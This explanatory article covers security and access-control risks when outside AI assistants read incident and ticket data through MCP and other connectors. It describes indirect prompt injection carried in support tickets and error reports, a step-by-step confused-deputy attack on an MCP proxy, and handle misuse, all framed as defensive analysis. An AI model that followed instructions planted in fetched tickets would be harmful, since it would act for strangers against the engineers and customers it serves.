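# Security and Access-Control Risks of Connecting Third-Party AI Agents to Incident and Ticket Data

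## What happens when an outside AI assistant is connected to an incident system?

Organisations use incident and ticket systems to record what has gone wrong and what they did about it. A record might begin as an automatic alert that a website has stopped responding, a customer complaint or an engineer's bug report. Staff then discuss, assign, update and eventually close it. *Incident data* here means all records of outages, security events, errors and support requests, including tickets, alerts, logs, timelines and the reviews that staff write afterwards.

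Companies now let AI assistants read incident and ticket data, and in some cases change it. The assistant is usually a *third-party agent*, meaning that the company running it neither owns nor hosts the data. It can call *tools*, which are named operations, such as listing incidents or closing a ticket, that a language model can request and other software carries out. An on-call engineer can ask the assistant what broke instead of searching several systems by hand. But this sends text from those systems to at least one more company, and into a model whose next action depends on the wording of what it reads.

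### What the records contain

People write incident records quickly to help colleagues restore a service, seldom with outside readers in mind. A security ticket may describe an unfixed weakness and the steps to reproduce it, which are as useful to an attacker as to the engineer. Support tickets contain customers' names, addresses, account numbers and screenshots. Engineers paste in the commands they ran or the configuration files that failed, including any passwords and access keys in them. On-call schedules show who can reset an account and how and when to reach that person, which helps anyone who wants to impersonate a member of staff. Reviews written after an outage are candid about missed warnings and poor decisions so that the team can learn from them, but they could also help a lawyer acting for an angry customer.

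Attackers do target such stores. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the helpdesk software of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), to take full control of the machine it ran on and copy out data. DIVD finds weaknesses in other people's systems and reports them to whoever can fix them. The breach exposed 15,409 email addresses, according to *DIVD Breach Exposed 15,409 Emails From Its CSIRT Ticket System* (Touil, 2026). DIVD concluded that the attackers had used an AI agent, but the agent was their own and got in through flaws in the helpdesk software, so the breach was not a failure of the Model Context Protocol.

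### The parts of an MCP connection

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), introduced in late 2024, is an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools offered by other systems. Before MCP, a developer who wanted to connect an assistant to a ticket system wrote a connector for that specific pair, so M assistants and N systems needed up to M × N connectors. With a shared standard, each assistant and each system needs one adapter, or M + N in total. For five assistants and twenty systems, that is 25 adapters instead of up to 100 connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, describes an intermediate stage in which AI companies ran their own plugin schemes, which tied developers to one supplier's models.

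A connection has four parts:

- The *application* is the program the user talks to, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It manages the conversation and sends text to the model.
- The *MCP client* is a component inside the application. It connects to a server and passes on the model's tool calls.
- The *MCP server* is the program that offers a system's data and actions to AI applications. An incident system's server might cover incidents, alerts and on-call schedules.
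- The *tools* are the separate operations on offer, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a statement of the inputs it accepts.

A server can also offer data for the model to read, such as a log file, and templates for common tasks. The model never connects directly to the incident database. The application sits between them, and Gaire and colleagues treat it as the security boundary because it can inspect and block tool calls. The application can connect to several servers at once and offer the model all their tools in a single list.

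Pellworth, an invented company, sells appointment-booking software to dental practices. It has a public support desk, where anyone with an email address can open a ticket. Its incident tool holds a record of every outage, and all staff can read most of these records. The tool also holds some private incidents that only named people can read, such as a suspected data theft or a complaint about an employee. An error tracker collects crash reports that Pellworth's software sends automatically, including from the browsers of dentists and their patients. Staff talk in a chat service. Four different software companies host these four systems, and Pellworth has connected one outside assistant, run by an AI company, to all of them.

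### One request, step by step

Suppose Pellworth's booking service goes down at 2:10 a.m. and comes back an hour later. At 9 a.m., an engineer opens the assistant and types "summarise last night's outage".

The client has already asked the incident tool's server for its list of tools. The application combines that list with the engineer's question and any earlier conversation, then sends it all to the model. The model has received no incident data yet, except any that the engineer typed.

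The model outputs a tool request as text, with the tool's name, such as "list incidents", and arguments, such as a start time and an end time. The application extracts the request, checks it against its own policy and may ask the engineer to approve it. Gaire and colleagues describe this human approval as the main defence against harmful actions by an agent, and often the only one.

The client then sends the request to the server in a standard message format, along with an access token, a credential that lets its holder call the system with stated permissions. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, the client first opened a session and then included the session's identifier in every later message. The release candidate for the 28 July 2026 revision removed that step, so each call is a self-contained request that any running copy of the server can handle. The call also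 names its tool in a header, so a gateway can route or rate-limit calls by tool without reading the body. The server must reject a call whose header and body don't match.

The server queries the incident database and returns two incidents, one of which is the outage. The application passes the result to the model. A title is too little to summarise, so the model takes the outage's incident number from the result and requests a second tool, which fetches the full timeline. Reading a timeline requires no further input from the engineer, but if a call did, such as confirmation before deleting something, the server could return a question instead of a result, and the client would repeat the call with the answer attached.

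The application receives the timeline, which contains the original alert, forty lines of log, messages that engineers copied from the chat service, a customer's complaint from the support desk, and a configuration file with a database password. The application adds all of this to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model for the third time. The model writes five sentences about a full disk and doesn't mention the password. The engineer is satisfied and pastes the five sentences into the chat service.

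The password has still travelled to the AI company. The copies that now exist follow from who runs each part:

| Place | What it holds | Company that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | The original timeline | The incident tool's maker |
| MCP server and its logs | The tool calls, and possibly the results | The incident tool's maker, if it hosts the server |
| The assistant's conversation history | The question, both tool results and the summary | The AI company |
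| The model's input | The same text, plus the tool descriptions | The AI company, or another company whose model it rents |
| The engineer's computer | The summary, and whatever the application stores locally | Pellworth |
| Chat service | The summary | The chat service's maker |

Some of these copies may last for seconds and others for years. MCP defines the format of the messages and leaves storage to the companies at either end. The July 2026 revision lets a server state how long certain results stay fresh and whether a client may share them between users, but those settings only cover the reuse of cached results. How long the AI company keeps a conversation depends on its contract with Pellworth and on the settings that Pellworth's administrators chose. Deleting the configuration file from the incident therefore no longer removes every copy of the password, so Pellworth has to change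 the password.

Other arrangements change where the copies end up. An MCP server can run on the engineer's own computer and fetch data from the incident tool over the internet, and the server's logs then belong to Pellworth. A company may route the traffic through a network provider's proxy, which adds another party on the path. Some incident tools offer an MCP tool that passes the question to the tool maker's own AI agent, so a second model reads the material. That agent may also search logs and telemetry (data that running software reports about itself) before it replies. The July 2026 revision also standardizes the labels that let engineers trace a single request from the application through the server to the systems behind it. These traces help engineers find faults and investigate misuse, but they can also put incident details into another monitoring system if developers attach the contents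 of calls to them.

### Connectors that do not use MCP

An assistant can reach incident data without MCP. Most online services offer a programming interface, a set of web addresses that other software sends requests to, and an AI company can write a connector that uses it directly. Anthropic's *Connect PagerDuty* describes one for PagerDuty, a service that alerts on-call engineers. The connector is part of Claude Tag, a public beta product that lets staff use the Claude model in their work channels. Claude can read incidents and on-call schedules through PagerDuty's interface, using its own credential rather than an employee's. A separate proxy adds the credential to each request as it leaves Anthropic's system, so neither the model nor the closed environment it works in ever holds the credential.

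This is a sound precaution, since a model cannot disclose a key it does not have, but the incident text still enters the model's input, just as it would over MCP. Pellworth would face the same questions with either kind of connector: which records the assistant can fetch, who wrote them, what else the assistant can do in the same conversation, and which companies end up with copies. MCP affects the size of the risk mainly because it makes connections easy to build, and a weakness in a common pattern of use then recurs wherever developers have copied that pattern.

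### Indirect prompt injection

The timeline in the example included a customer's complaint. If the customer had included an instruction for the assistant to do something the engineer never asked for, the model would have received it along with everything else. *Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which instructions hidden in content the model reads change what the model does. The attack is indirect because the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant and only has to write something the assistant will later fetch. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs among the possible carriers.

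The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. That stream includes the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the engineer's question and the forty lines of log. Applications label these segments, and AI companies train their models to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than the contents of a tool result. These measures help, but the labels are part of the same stream, and the weighting is a tendency the model learned in training, with no separate program to enforce it.

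Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program inserts it into its own command, which the database then runs. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models in ordinary use have no separate channel for data. A strict separation would also be hard to define, because much of what people write in tickets is a request. For example, "Please reopen this, it is still broken" describes a fault and also gives an instruction that an assistant might be right to follow.

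Hostile text in a ticket is less of a risk to older integrations, in which a developer decides in advance which calls the program makes. A program that copies tickets from one system to another, for example, copies an odd sentence like any other. In an MCP application, as Gaire and colleagues point out, the model chooses the calls based on its context, so a sentence in a ticket can affect which tool runs and with what arguments. The resulting call carries a valid token and a correctly formed request, so a conventional firewall cannot detect that it was prompted by a stranger's complaint rather than by the engineer.

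Strangers can put text into at least two of Pellworth's four connected systems. The support desk accepts tickets from anyone, and the error tracker accepts reports from browsers that Pellworth does not control. The assistant is also connected to the incident tool and the chat service, so a stranger's text and the contents of a private incident can end up in the same conversation.

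## Whose authority does the assistant act with?

The incident tool's server checks the access token sent with each tool call to decide whether to carry out the call. The assistant can therefore do at most what the token allows, and Pellworth has to decide whose permissions the token carries. It can let each employee delegate their own permissions to the assistant, give the assistant a key that everyone shares, or create a separate account for the assistant.

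| Arrangement | What the assistant can reach | Name in the incident tool's log | When an employee leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token for each user | At most what that user may see and do | The user | Access ends once an administrator disables the user's account or revokes the token |
| A shared key | Everything the key covers, whoever is asking | A service, or the key itself | The key keeps working, so an administrator must replace it if the leaver had a copy |
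| An account for the agent | Everything the account covers, whoever is asking | The agent | The agent keeps working, but may have lost the person who looked after it |

### User tokens, shared keys and agent accounts

Tokens for individual users usually come from OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to their account on another service without sharing their password. The incident platform Rootly issues such tokens and says they can never exceed the permissions of the user who authorised them. At Pellworth, an engineer who isn't allowed to open the private incident about a colleague can't reach it through the assistant either, but the manager handling the complaint can.

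Plain, which makes a support-ticket system, offers only this method on its MCP server, and whatever the assistant writes there appears under the user's name. An auditor can then find a responsible person quickly. But a reply prompted by an instruction hidden in a ticket would look the same as one the user requested, so an investigator would also need the assistant's record of the conversation.

A shared key is a long random string that an administrator creates in the incident tool and pastes into the assistant's settings. Workato's *PagerDuty*, a guide to connecting that alerting service, distinguishes a general key, which gives access to every object in the customer's account, from a personal key, which is limited by the user's permissions. If Pellworth's incident tool worked the same way and the assistant held a general key, a new starter on the support desk could ask the assistant about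 the suspected data theft and get information she couldn't get from the incident tool directly. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* because someone without its legitimate authority can trick it into using that authority for them, in this case just by asking a question. The log would be little help in identifying her afterwards. TrueFoundry, whose software connects agents to other companies' tools, warns in its instructions for one incident platform that the platform doesn't attribute actions taken with an API key to a person.

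Companies still choose shared keys because the keys keep working after the people who created them leave. Pylon's *What permissions should my PagerDuty API key have?* (2024) recommends a general key over a user's for this reason, and asks for write access so that Pylon's support software can create alerts. Oomnitza's *What happens if a user does not have access permissions* supports the concern, explaining that when an administrator revokes a user, the user's Oomnitza token stops working, as does any automatic job that relies on it. A general key is a tolerable risk for a program that only creates alerts, but an agent that chooses its own API calls after reading strangers' text could use all of the key's permissions.

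An agent can have its own account, with its own name and role, as Claude Tag does with its separate credential for PagerDuty. Checkly's *MCP security and permissions* describes service keys separate from users' keys for its monitoring product, and AWS offers a form of OAuth in which a program proves its own identity without a browser or a user. A separate account distinguishes the agent's actions from people's in the log, but the log then omits who made the request. The confused deputy problem also remains, because everyone who can talk to the agent acts with the same permissions. The fewer records and actions the administrator allows the account, the less damage it can do.

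The user's own token is the better choice when a person is asking the questions, because the incident tool's existing rules on private incidents still apply. That token doesn't suit an agent that sorts alerts overnight, when nobody is there to sign in. Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* describes the same division for its server, which mainly uses OAuth but accepts API tokens for bots and other unattended programs if an administrator enables them.

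In all three arrangements, the AI company may end up storing the credential. Okta's *Threat Research* describes how customers of Microsoft Security Copilot supply passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets for their other security tools, which Microsoft keeps on its servers. An attacker who broke into such a store would gain more from a key that works for years than from a token that expires within the hour. Elastic's *OAuth for MCP clients* recommends OAuth for interactive use partly because its tokens are short-lived and the user or an administrator can revoke them at any time.

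### How an MCP client obtains a token

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a server can comply with the protocol and still answer anyone who can reach it. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, recommends an OAuth procedure for servers that clients reach over the web. Servers on the user's own computer should instead take credentials from that computer's environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file.

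Suppose Pellworth's engineer first connects the assistant to the incident tool, and the tool's maker has implemented the full procedure. The procedure involves the MCP client, the MCP server and an *authorisation server*, which signs users in and issues tokens. The client first calls the MCP server without a token. The MCP server rejects the call and returns the location of a document listing the authorisation servers it works with. The client chooses one and fetches another document listing that server's addresses and supported security features.

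The authorisation server must now identify the program making the request. If the AI company and the incident tool's maker already have an arrangement, the client uses the identifier they agreed on. Otherwise, under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client should present a web address as its identifier. The address leads to a short document in which the AI company gives the client's name and its *redirect addresses*, where the authorisation server may send the user's browser afterwards. The authorisation server fetches the document and checks that the identifier inside it matches the address exactly. An attacker can't easily pose as the AI company's client, since the document is on the AI company's own website. This format, called a Client ID Metadata Document, was still a draft when version 02 was issued in July (Parecki and Smith, 2026, *OAuth Client ID Metadata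 Document*). An older method, *dynamic client registration*, lets an unknown program register itself with details it chooses. The July revision deprecates this method but keeps it for compatibility.

Next the client opens the authorisation server's sign-in page in the engineer's browser. She signs in, sees which program is requesting access, and approves. The authorisation server then sends her browser back to the redirect address with an *authorisation code*, which the client can exchange once for a token. The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it.

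A technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless. Before opening the browser, the client invents a random secret, the verifier *v*, and includes only its hash in the request:

*c* = SHA-256(*v*)

When the client redeems the code, it sends *v* directly to the authorisation server, which computes SHA-256(*v*) and issues a token only if the result equals the *c* it received earlier. A thief who has both the code and *c* can't produce *v*, because the hash is infeasible to reverse. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the client to stop if the authorisation server doesn't list PKCE among its features.

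Before redeeming the code, the client also checks which server issued it. Pellworth's assistant deals with several authorisation servers, and a dishonest one could try to make the client send it a code issued by an honest one. To prevent this, the client records the issuer it expects and compares it with the name in the reply. Under the July revision, the client must make this comparison whenever the name is present. Authorisation servers "should" include the name but don't yet have to. According to the specification, a future revision is expected to make it compulsory.

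### Binding the token to one server

The client uses a field called the *resource parameter* to name the MCP server it intends to call, both in the browser request and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorisation server can then write that name into the token as its *audience*, the system that may accept the token. On every call, the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it and reject the token if it was not.

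This prevents a dishonest operator from using a token on another service. Suppose the engineer also connects the assistant to a free dashboard run by such an operator, who lists the incident tool's authorisation server as the dashboard's own. With the engineer's approval, the assistant gets a genuine token from that server and sends it to the dashboard. The operator then tries the token on the incident tool. If the token names the dashboard as its audience, the incident tool's server rejects it. If the authorisation server ignored the resource parameter, or the incident tool's server did not check the audience, the operator could read incidents as the engineer.

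So the protection works only if developers at two or three companies implement it correctly. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software and so has an interest in saying this, wrote in September that many implementations still omit both the parameter and the check, although both date from June 2025.

For the same reason, MCP prohibits *token passthrough*, in which a server forwards the token it received to another system. MCP servers often need data from other systems. For example, the incident tool's server might fetch crash reports from the error tracker. Forwarding the engineer's token would be easiest for the developer, but MCP requires the server to obtain a separate token from the error tracker's own authorisation server.

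If the error tracker accepted forwarded tokens, it would have to accept tokens meant for the incident tool. Anyone who stole such a token from one system could then use it on the other, so both would be only as secure as the weaker one. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that a client with a token for the error tracker could bypass the MCP server and any limits and monitoring there. The error tracker's log might also attribute the request to an identity other than the server that forwarded it, which would mislead an investigator. If the systems use separate tokens, the developer has to implement a second authorisation procedure and could make mistakes in it.

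### The confused deputy attack on a proxy

Some companies reach their tools through a proxy. To the assistant, the proxy is an MCP server. To the incident tool, it is a client, and it may use one fixed client identifier for every assistant behind it. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this, and at Pellworth it would go as follows:

1. The engineer connects the genuine assistant through the proxy. The incident tool's authorisation server asks whether she trusts the proxy, she agrees, and it stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again.
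2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the proxy by dynamic client registration, and gives a redirect address that he controls.
3. He sends the engineer a link that starts an authorisation request for his client, and she clicks it.
4. The request reaches the incident tool's authorisation server under the proxy's fixed identifier. The server finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
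5. The proxy receives the authorisation code, exchanges it for a token to the incident tool, and issues a code of its own, which it sends to the attacker's redirect address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, and can now use the incident tool as the engineer.

The engineer consented to the proxy once, for one assistant, and the proxy let an attacker's client use that consent. The incident tool can't distinguish the two clients because both use the proxy's identifier. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the attacker's client began the request, so the attacker has the verifier.

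The attack needs all four conditions: the fixed identifier, dynamic registration at the proxy, the consent cookie, and a proxy that forwards requests without asking for consent itself. MCP requires proxies to remove the last condition by showing their own consent page before contacting the incident tool. The page must name the client, the permissions it is requesting and the redirect address. The proxy must record each user's answer separately for each client, and accept only a redirect address that exactly matches the registered one. The engineer would then see an unfamiliar program asking for access to her incidents. She might not read the page before approving, since the Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts lead users to approve requests blindly.

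Weak client registration can let an attacker take over a user's session without a proxy or a cookie. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gives AI coding tools access to application error data. The server let anyone register a client with any redirect address. An attacker who persuaded a user to follow a link and approve the request would have received the authorisation code and taken over the user's MCP session. The researchers confirmed the flaw without attacking real users, and it was assigned CVE-2026-26390.

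All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw. On 114 of them, an anonymous client could register any redirect address. On 81, a client could omit PKCE or downgrade it to a form that gives no protection, and 72 didn't show the user where the authorization code would go. However, the team chose servers with dynamic registration because it could test them without arranging access by hand, and it left out 316 behind strict company access controls. The results are therefore strong evidence that open registration is dangerous as developers have built it, but much weaker evidence about a large incident platform that admits only approved clients.

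A server can also give one user's access to another by storing credentials carelessly. Many MCP servers obtain a credential for the system behind them once and reuse it for later calls. If the server doesn't check who is making each call, later callers get the first caller's access. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 servers, using live tests where the code left doubt, and found that 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorisation of this kind. They classed 37.8% of servers for analytics and monitoring, the category closest to incident data, as secure, the lowest share of any category. A stored credential is harmless on a laptop where one person runs one assistant, but becomes a breach when several people or programs can reach the server. The survey covers code that can be run in either setting.

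### How the rules changed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as a way to connect programs on a single computer, where authorisation between them mattered less. Zhou and colleagues trace its authorisation rules up to November 2025, and the protocol's *Key Changes* lists those from July 2026.

| Revision | What it changed |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Set no authorisation rules and left the matter to each developer |
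| 26 March 2025 | Introduced a procedure based on OAuth 2.1, with PKCE, and recommended dynamic client registration |
| 18 June 2025 | Required servers to say where their authorisation server is, clients to send the resource parameter, and servers to check the audience |
| 25 November 2025 | Made Client ID Metadata Documents the preferred method of registration and kept dynamic registration as a fallback |
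| 28 July 2026 | Deprecated dynamic registration, required clients to check the issuer's name when present, and barred them from reusing one authorisation server's client credentials with another |

The March 2025 revision recommended dynamic registration, which the July 2026 revision deprecates, and a server built to the earlier advice may still use it. The maintainers promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so dynamic registration will remain part of the protocol until mid-2027 at the earliest.

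The July revision removed sessions, which also changes what a server's developer has to protect. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished export of last quarter's incidents, now creates a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers regard this as an improvement because the model can see the handle and use it across tools. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can obtain a handle or substitute one. Kale also objects that each server's developer now has to prevent misuse, a duty that previously belonged to the protocol.

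A handle acts as a credential only on a server that fails to check whose it is, so Kale's title goes too far, though Kale is right about who has to do the work. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and advises them to store data under both the handle and the user's identity from the verified token. An attacker with a stolen handle and his own token would then get nothing. The danger isn't new, since session identifiers also needed protection from theft. The check doesn't help if planted text leads the engineer's own assistant to use her handle, because the token and handle are both valid and the request passes.

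### How many servers still use long-lived keys

In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) argues that servers from MCP's first year probably carry assumptions the specification has since dropped. Surveys support the general point, although they sampled very different groups of servers.

Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* covers more than 5,000 open-source servers. About 88% required some credential, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Long-lived keys were common, but using them didn't necessarily break the specification. Many open-source servers run on people's own computers, where the specification doesn't call for OAuth.

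Zhou and colleagues looked instead at 7,973 live servers reachable over the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Just under half of the servers that required authentication therefore used fixed credentials. Most of the sampled servers without authentication were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, with names, addresses and phone numbers.

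Padilla (2026) reports the highest figure in *Exposed by Design*, where 91.8% of the 414 internet-facing servers he tested in July lacked OAuth. In his wider collection, 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one round had disappeared about three days later. Such short lifespans are more typical of experiments than of a supplier's ticket system, which probably explains part of the gap between his result and Zhou's.

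All three surveys found that developers of MCP servers often skip OAuth. None gives a rate for incident platforms, several of which offer OAuth, and their data is too old to show how many servers have adopted the July 2026 rules. Pellworth would learn more by asking each of its four suppliers which revision its server follows and whether that server checks the audience of every token.

### Central control by the employer

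With ordinary OAuth, each Pellworth employee connects each system separately, and the company has no single place to see or end those connections. The MCP extension *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* addresses this and builds on the Cross App Access protocol, which Okta promotes in *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security*. Okta is an *identity provider*, a service that checks employees' logins for their employer.

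Under the extension, Pellworth's administrator decides in the identity provider which assistants may connect to which servers, and for which groups of staff. When an employee signs in to the assistant, the identity provider gives the client a signed statement of who the employee is. The client exchanges this statement for an access token at the incident tool's authorisation server, with no separate consent page. When the employee leaves, the administrator removes their access in one place, although a token already issued may work until it expires. An attacker's self-registered client can't get a token this way, but the incident tool's maker would also have to close the ordinary route to keep it out.

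The maintainers have declared the extension stable, and Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it. Adoption elsewhere is uneven. The Model Context Protocol announcement lists the ticket-system makers Atlassian and Linear among the first servers, but Atlassian describes its support as a private beta. WorkOS reports that Claude later added the monitoring service Datadog and the chat service Slack, and that Okta was the only identity provider at launch. Auth0's part for AI applications is in early access, and the format of the signed statement is still a draft standard. Pellworth could therefore use central control for at most some of its systems, and only with a supported identity provider. If an engineer pastes a shared key into the assistant's settings, the identity provider has no record of the connection and cannot end it.

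## How narrowly can its access be limited?

An assistant needs only one incident record to summarize last night's outage for an engineer, but her token often lets it fetch everything she can read. Administrators can limit an assistant's access at six levels, although few products offer all six.

| Level | What the administrator decides | Example at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Whether the assistant may connect at all | The incident tool, but not the error tracker |
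| Tool | Which operations the model can request | Fetching a timeline, but not the on-call schedule |
| Action | Whether the assistant may write as well as read | Reading incidents, but not closing them |
| Record | Which incidents the assistant can open | Everything except private incidents |
| Field | Which parts of a record it receives | The timeline without phone numbers |
| Time | How long the credential works | Until the engineer's shift ends |

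A *scope* is a named permission attached to a token, such as reading incidents. When an assistant uses an employee's token, it can do only what the employee's own permissions and the token's scopes both allow. If *U* is the set of things the employee may do and *S* is the set the scopes cover, the assistant gets the overlap:

access = *U* ∩ *S*

Scopes can restrict what an assistant does on a user's behalf, but they can't give it rights the user lacks. PagerDuty's *Scoped OAuth Apps* describes this rule for third-party apps. Atlassian's *Jira Service Management Incident API scopes*, dated July 2024, gives the example of an app that has the scope to write incidents but still fails to perform an operation because the user lacks administrator rights. With a shared key, only the key's own permissions apply.

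### Four products compared

PagerDuty, incident.io and Grafana each provide an MCP server for their own incident data. Anthropic's PagerDuty connector for Claude calls PagerDuty's ordinary programming interface instead. As of December 2026, the suppliers' documentation describes these controls:

| Product | Tools | Reading and writing | Individual incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty's MCP server | A proxy can filter the local version's tools, and scopes limit the hosted version | The local version is read-only unless someone starts it with a write flag | A user's token reaches what the user can read |
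| incident.io's MCP server | A key's permissions determine which tools work | A key has separate permissions to view, create and edit incidents | Users see what their dashboard shows, and a key needs an extra permission for private incidents |
| Grafana's MCP server | Administrators choose tools by category or name | Each tool has a listed permission or role, and the server has a read-only mode | Incident tools depend on a general role |
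| Claude's PagerDuty connector | Administrators can restrict web paths and request types | The key is read-only or read-write | The connector has no setting, so Claude reaches whatever the key can read |

PagerDuty customers can run the local server on their own computers. It offers only read tools unless someone starts it with the write flag. PagerDuty's *Tools Overview* gives totals of 37 read tools and 18 write tools, but its itemised list has 42 and 22, so an administrator should review the list rather than rely on the totals.

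The flag turns on all the write tools, so an agent that only needs to add notes to incidents also gets tools that delete teams and publish posts on status pages. PagerDuty's *Write Tools* recommends further filtering so that the model sees only the write tools it needs.

Filtering tools limits an agent's access less when one tool does several jobs. Elastic's *PagerDuty connector* describes a single tool on PagerDuty's hosted server that creates and updates incidents, adds notes, calls in more responders and starts workflows. An administrator who allows this tool so that the agent can add notes also allows the agent to resolve incidents. PagerDuty's scopes probably can't permit one without the other either, because they separate reading from writing for each type of resource, such as incidents or services.

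incident.io's *API keys* describes finer permissions, which can let an overnight agent open incidents but not edit, merge or cancel them. But some tools are hard to class as reading or writing. incident.io's *Remote MCP server* lists one that passes requests to the company's own AI agent, which both investigates incidents and carries out management actions. An administrator can learn little from the tool's name about what it can do, so the key's permissions matter more.

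Another incident.io tool queries logs and dashboards on every monitoring platform the customer has connected to incident.io's AI investigation product. If Pellworth's incident tool had the same feature, the assistant could reach a monitoring system's logs even if Pellworth had left that system off the assistant's list. An administrator therefore has to check which other systems each connected system can reach. incident.io has a separate permission for querying restricted sources, which covers some of this data.

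Grafana's *MCP tools reference* lists the permissions each tool requires. An administrator can limit the server's account to querying one log store or reading one dashboard. Access to incident tools is coarser, because it depends on general roles: Viewer for reading and Editor for writing. The tool that finds unusual error patterns in logs also requires the Editor role, so an account that can use it can create incidents. Grafana suggests the Editor role as a quicker way to set up the whole server, but acknowledges that it is less precise than choosing permissions individually.

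### Limits on records and fields

Incident.io makes incidents visible to the whole organisation by default. Someone can make an incident private when they declare it or later. According to incident.io's *Private incidents*, four groups can then read it:

- people with an individual invitation
- members of teams that have access, including their sub-teams
- anyone with the organisation-wide permission to manage private incidents
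- administrators of the company's Slack workspace, who can reach any private channel

An employee who connects an assistant by signing in sees the same data through it as on the dashboard, so the dashboard's access rules still apply. With an API key, the basic viewing permission covers public incidents, and a second permission adds every private one. The permissions list has no option for reading only some private incidents or only one team's incidents, although keys can be limited by team for schedules and workflows.

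Signing in gives finer control over which records an assistant can reach, but an API key can better limit what the assistant does with them, because an administrator can make the key read-only. The sign-in instructions don't describe a read-only option, so an employee who can edit incidents should assume that her assistant can edit them too.

Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* explains that the connector's restrictions on web paths and request types control which parts of a programming interface Claude can call, not which records come back. To limit the records, the administrator has to limit the account in the connected system whose credential Claude uses. This is difficult with the general read-only key that Anthropic recommends for PagerDuty, which covers the whole account. The administrator could instead use a key from a dedicated PagerDuty user with limited rights.

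Everyone in a channel shares Claude's credential, and Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that members can therefore get Claude to read things they can't access directly. Anthropic notes that administrators can set each channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. For PagerDuty, it advises using a read-write key only in a private incident channel. Administrators have to set these limits themselves, because the first credential they add for a service from the main connectors page works in every channel as soon as they save it.

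Other suppliers apply their existing record rules to MCP calls. ServiceNow, whose software runs corporate help desks, applies its row and field restrictions to each call. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar arrangement, in which calls inherit the user's permissions. It also describes a feature that lets an administrator write a fixed query and offer it as a tool. If Pellworth's support desk had this feature, an administrator could offer "open tickets from the past week" as the only query, and the model could not widen it.

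Field restrictions work best when each kind of information has its own field. Incident.io, for example, has a separate permission for seeing staff members' full phone numbers in their notification settings, but that permission can't hide a number an engineer pasted into a timeline. Much of the sensitive material in incident data is in such free text, so a company may have to restrict the whole record or remove the material before the assistant reads it.

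Limiting which records an assistant can read can also make its answers misleading. Pylon's *What permissions should my incident.io API token have?* warns that, without a permission for private incidents, search results may omit them with no error message. Pellworth's assistant could then report that there were no security incidents last month when there were some its key couldn't read. The administrator should tell staff which records the assistant can't search.

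### Limits on time

Time limits apply mainly to credentials. An incident.io API key works until someone deletes it. PagerDuty's scoped tokens expire after 30 days, whereas its older keys had no expiry date, according to Plushcap's summary of a PagerDuty announcement. PagerDuty's *See It, Approve It, Revoke It* describes a typical problem with permanent keys, in which an employee who has since left gave a supplier a key two years ago, and nobody knows what would break if the company revoked it.

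PagerDuty's scoped apps would help limit access, because an administrator has to approve each outside app and can later revoke its tokens. However, public scoped apps are still in early access, and older apps without resource scopes continue to work. When an account first gets the feature, PagerDuty marks as installed any apps that users had already authorised, so the administrator still has to review them.

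A token that expired after one task would be safer. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it planned to let users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. A date range in a tool call doesn't limit what the token can access. If an engineer asks about last night, the model will probably request last night's incidents, but the same token lets it request last year's.

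### How many incidents can a support worker reach?

Suppose Pellworth has 2,000 incidents and 50 employees. Everyone can read 1,940 of the incidents. The other 60 are private: 40 concern security and 20 concern complaints about staff. The employees have different rights:

| Employees | Number of people | Private incidents each can read | People × incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Administrators | 2 | 60 | 120 |
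| Security team | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| Personnel managers | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Support workers | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | | **430** |

Each support worker has an invitation to two security incidents that began as customer complaints. What she can reach through the assistant depends on the credential:

| Credential | Ordinary incidents | Private incidents | Total |
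|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Her own token | 1,940 | 2 | 1,942 |
| A shared key without private access | 1,940 | 0 | 1,940 |
| A shared key that reads everything | 1,940 | 60 | 2,000 |

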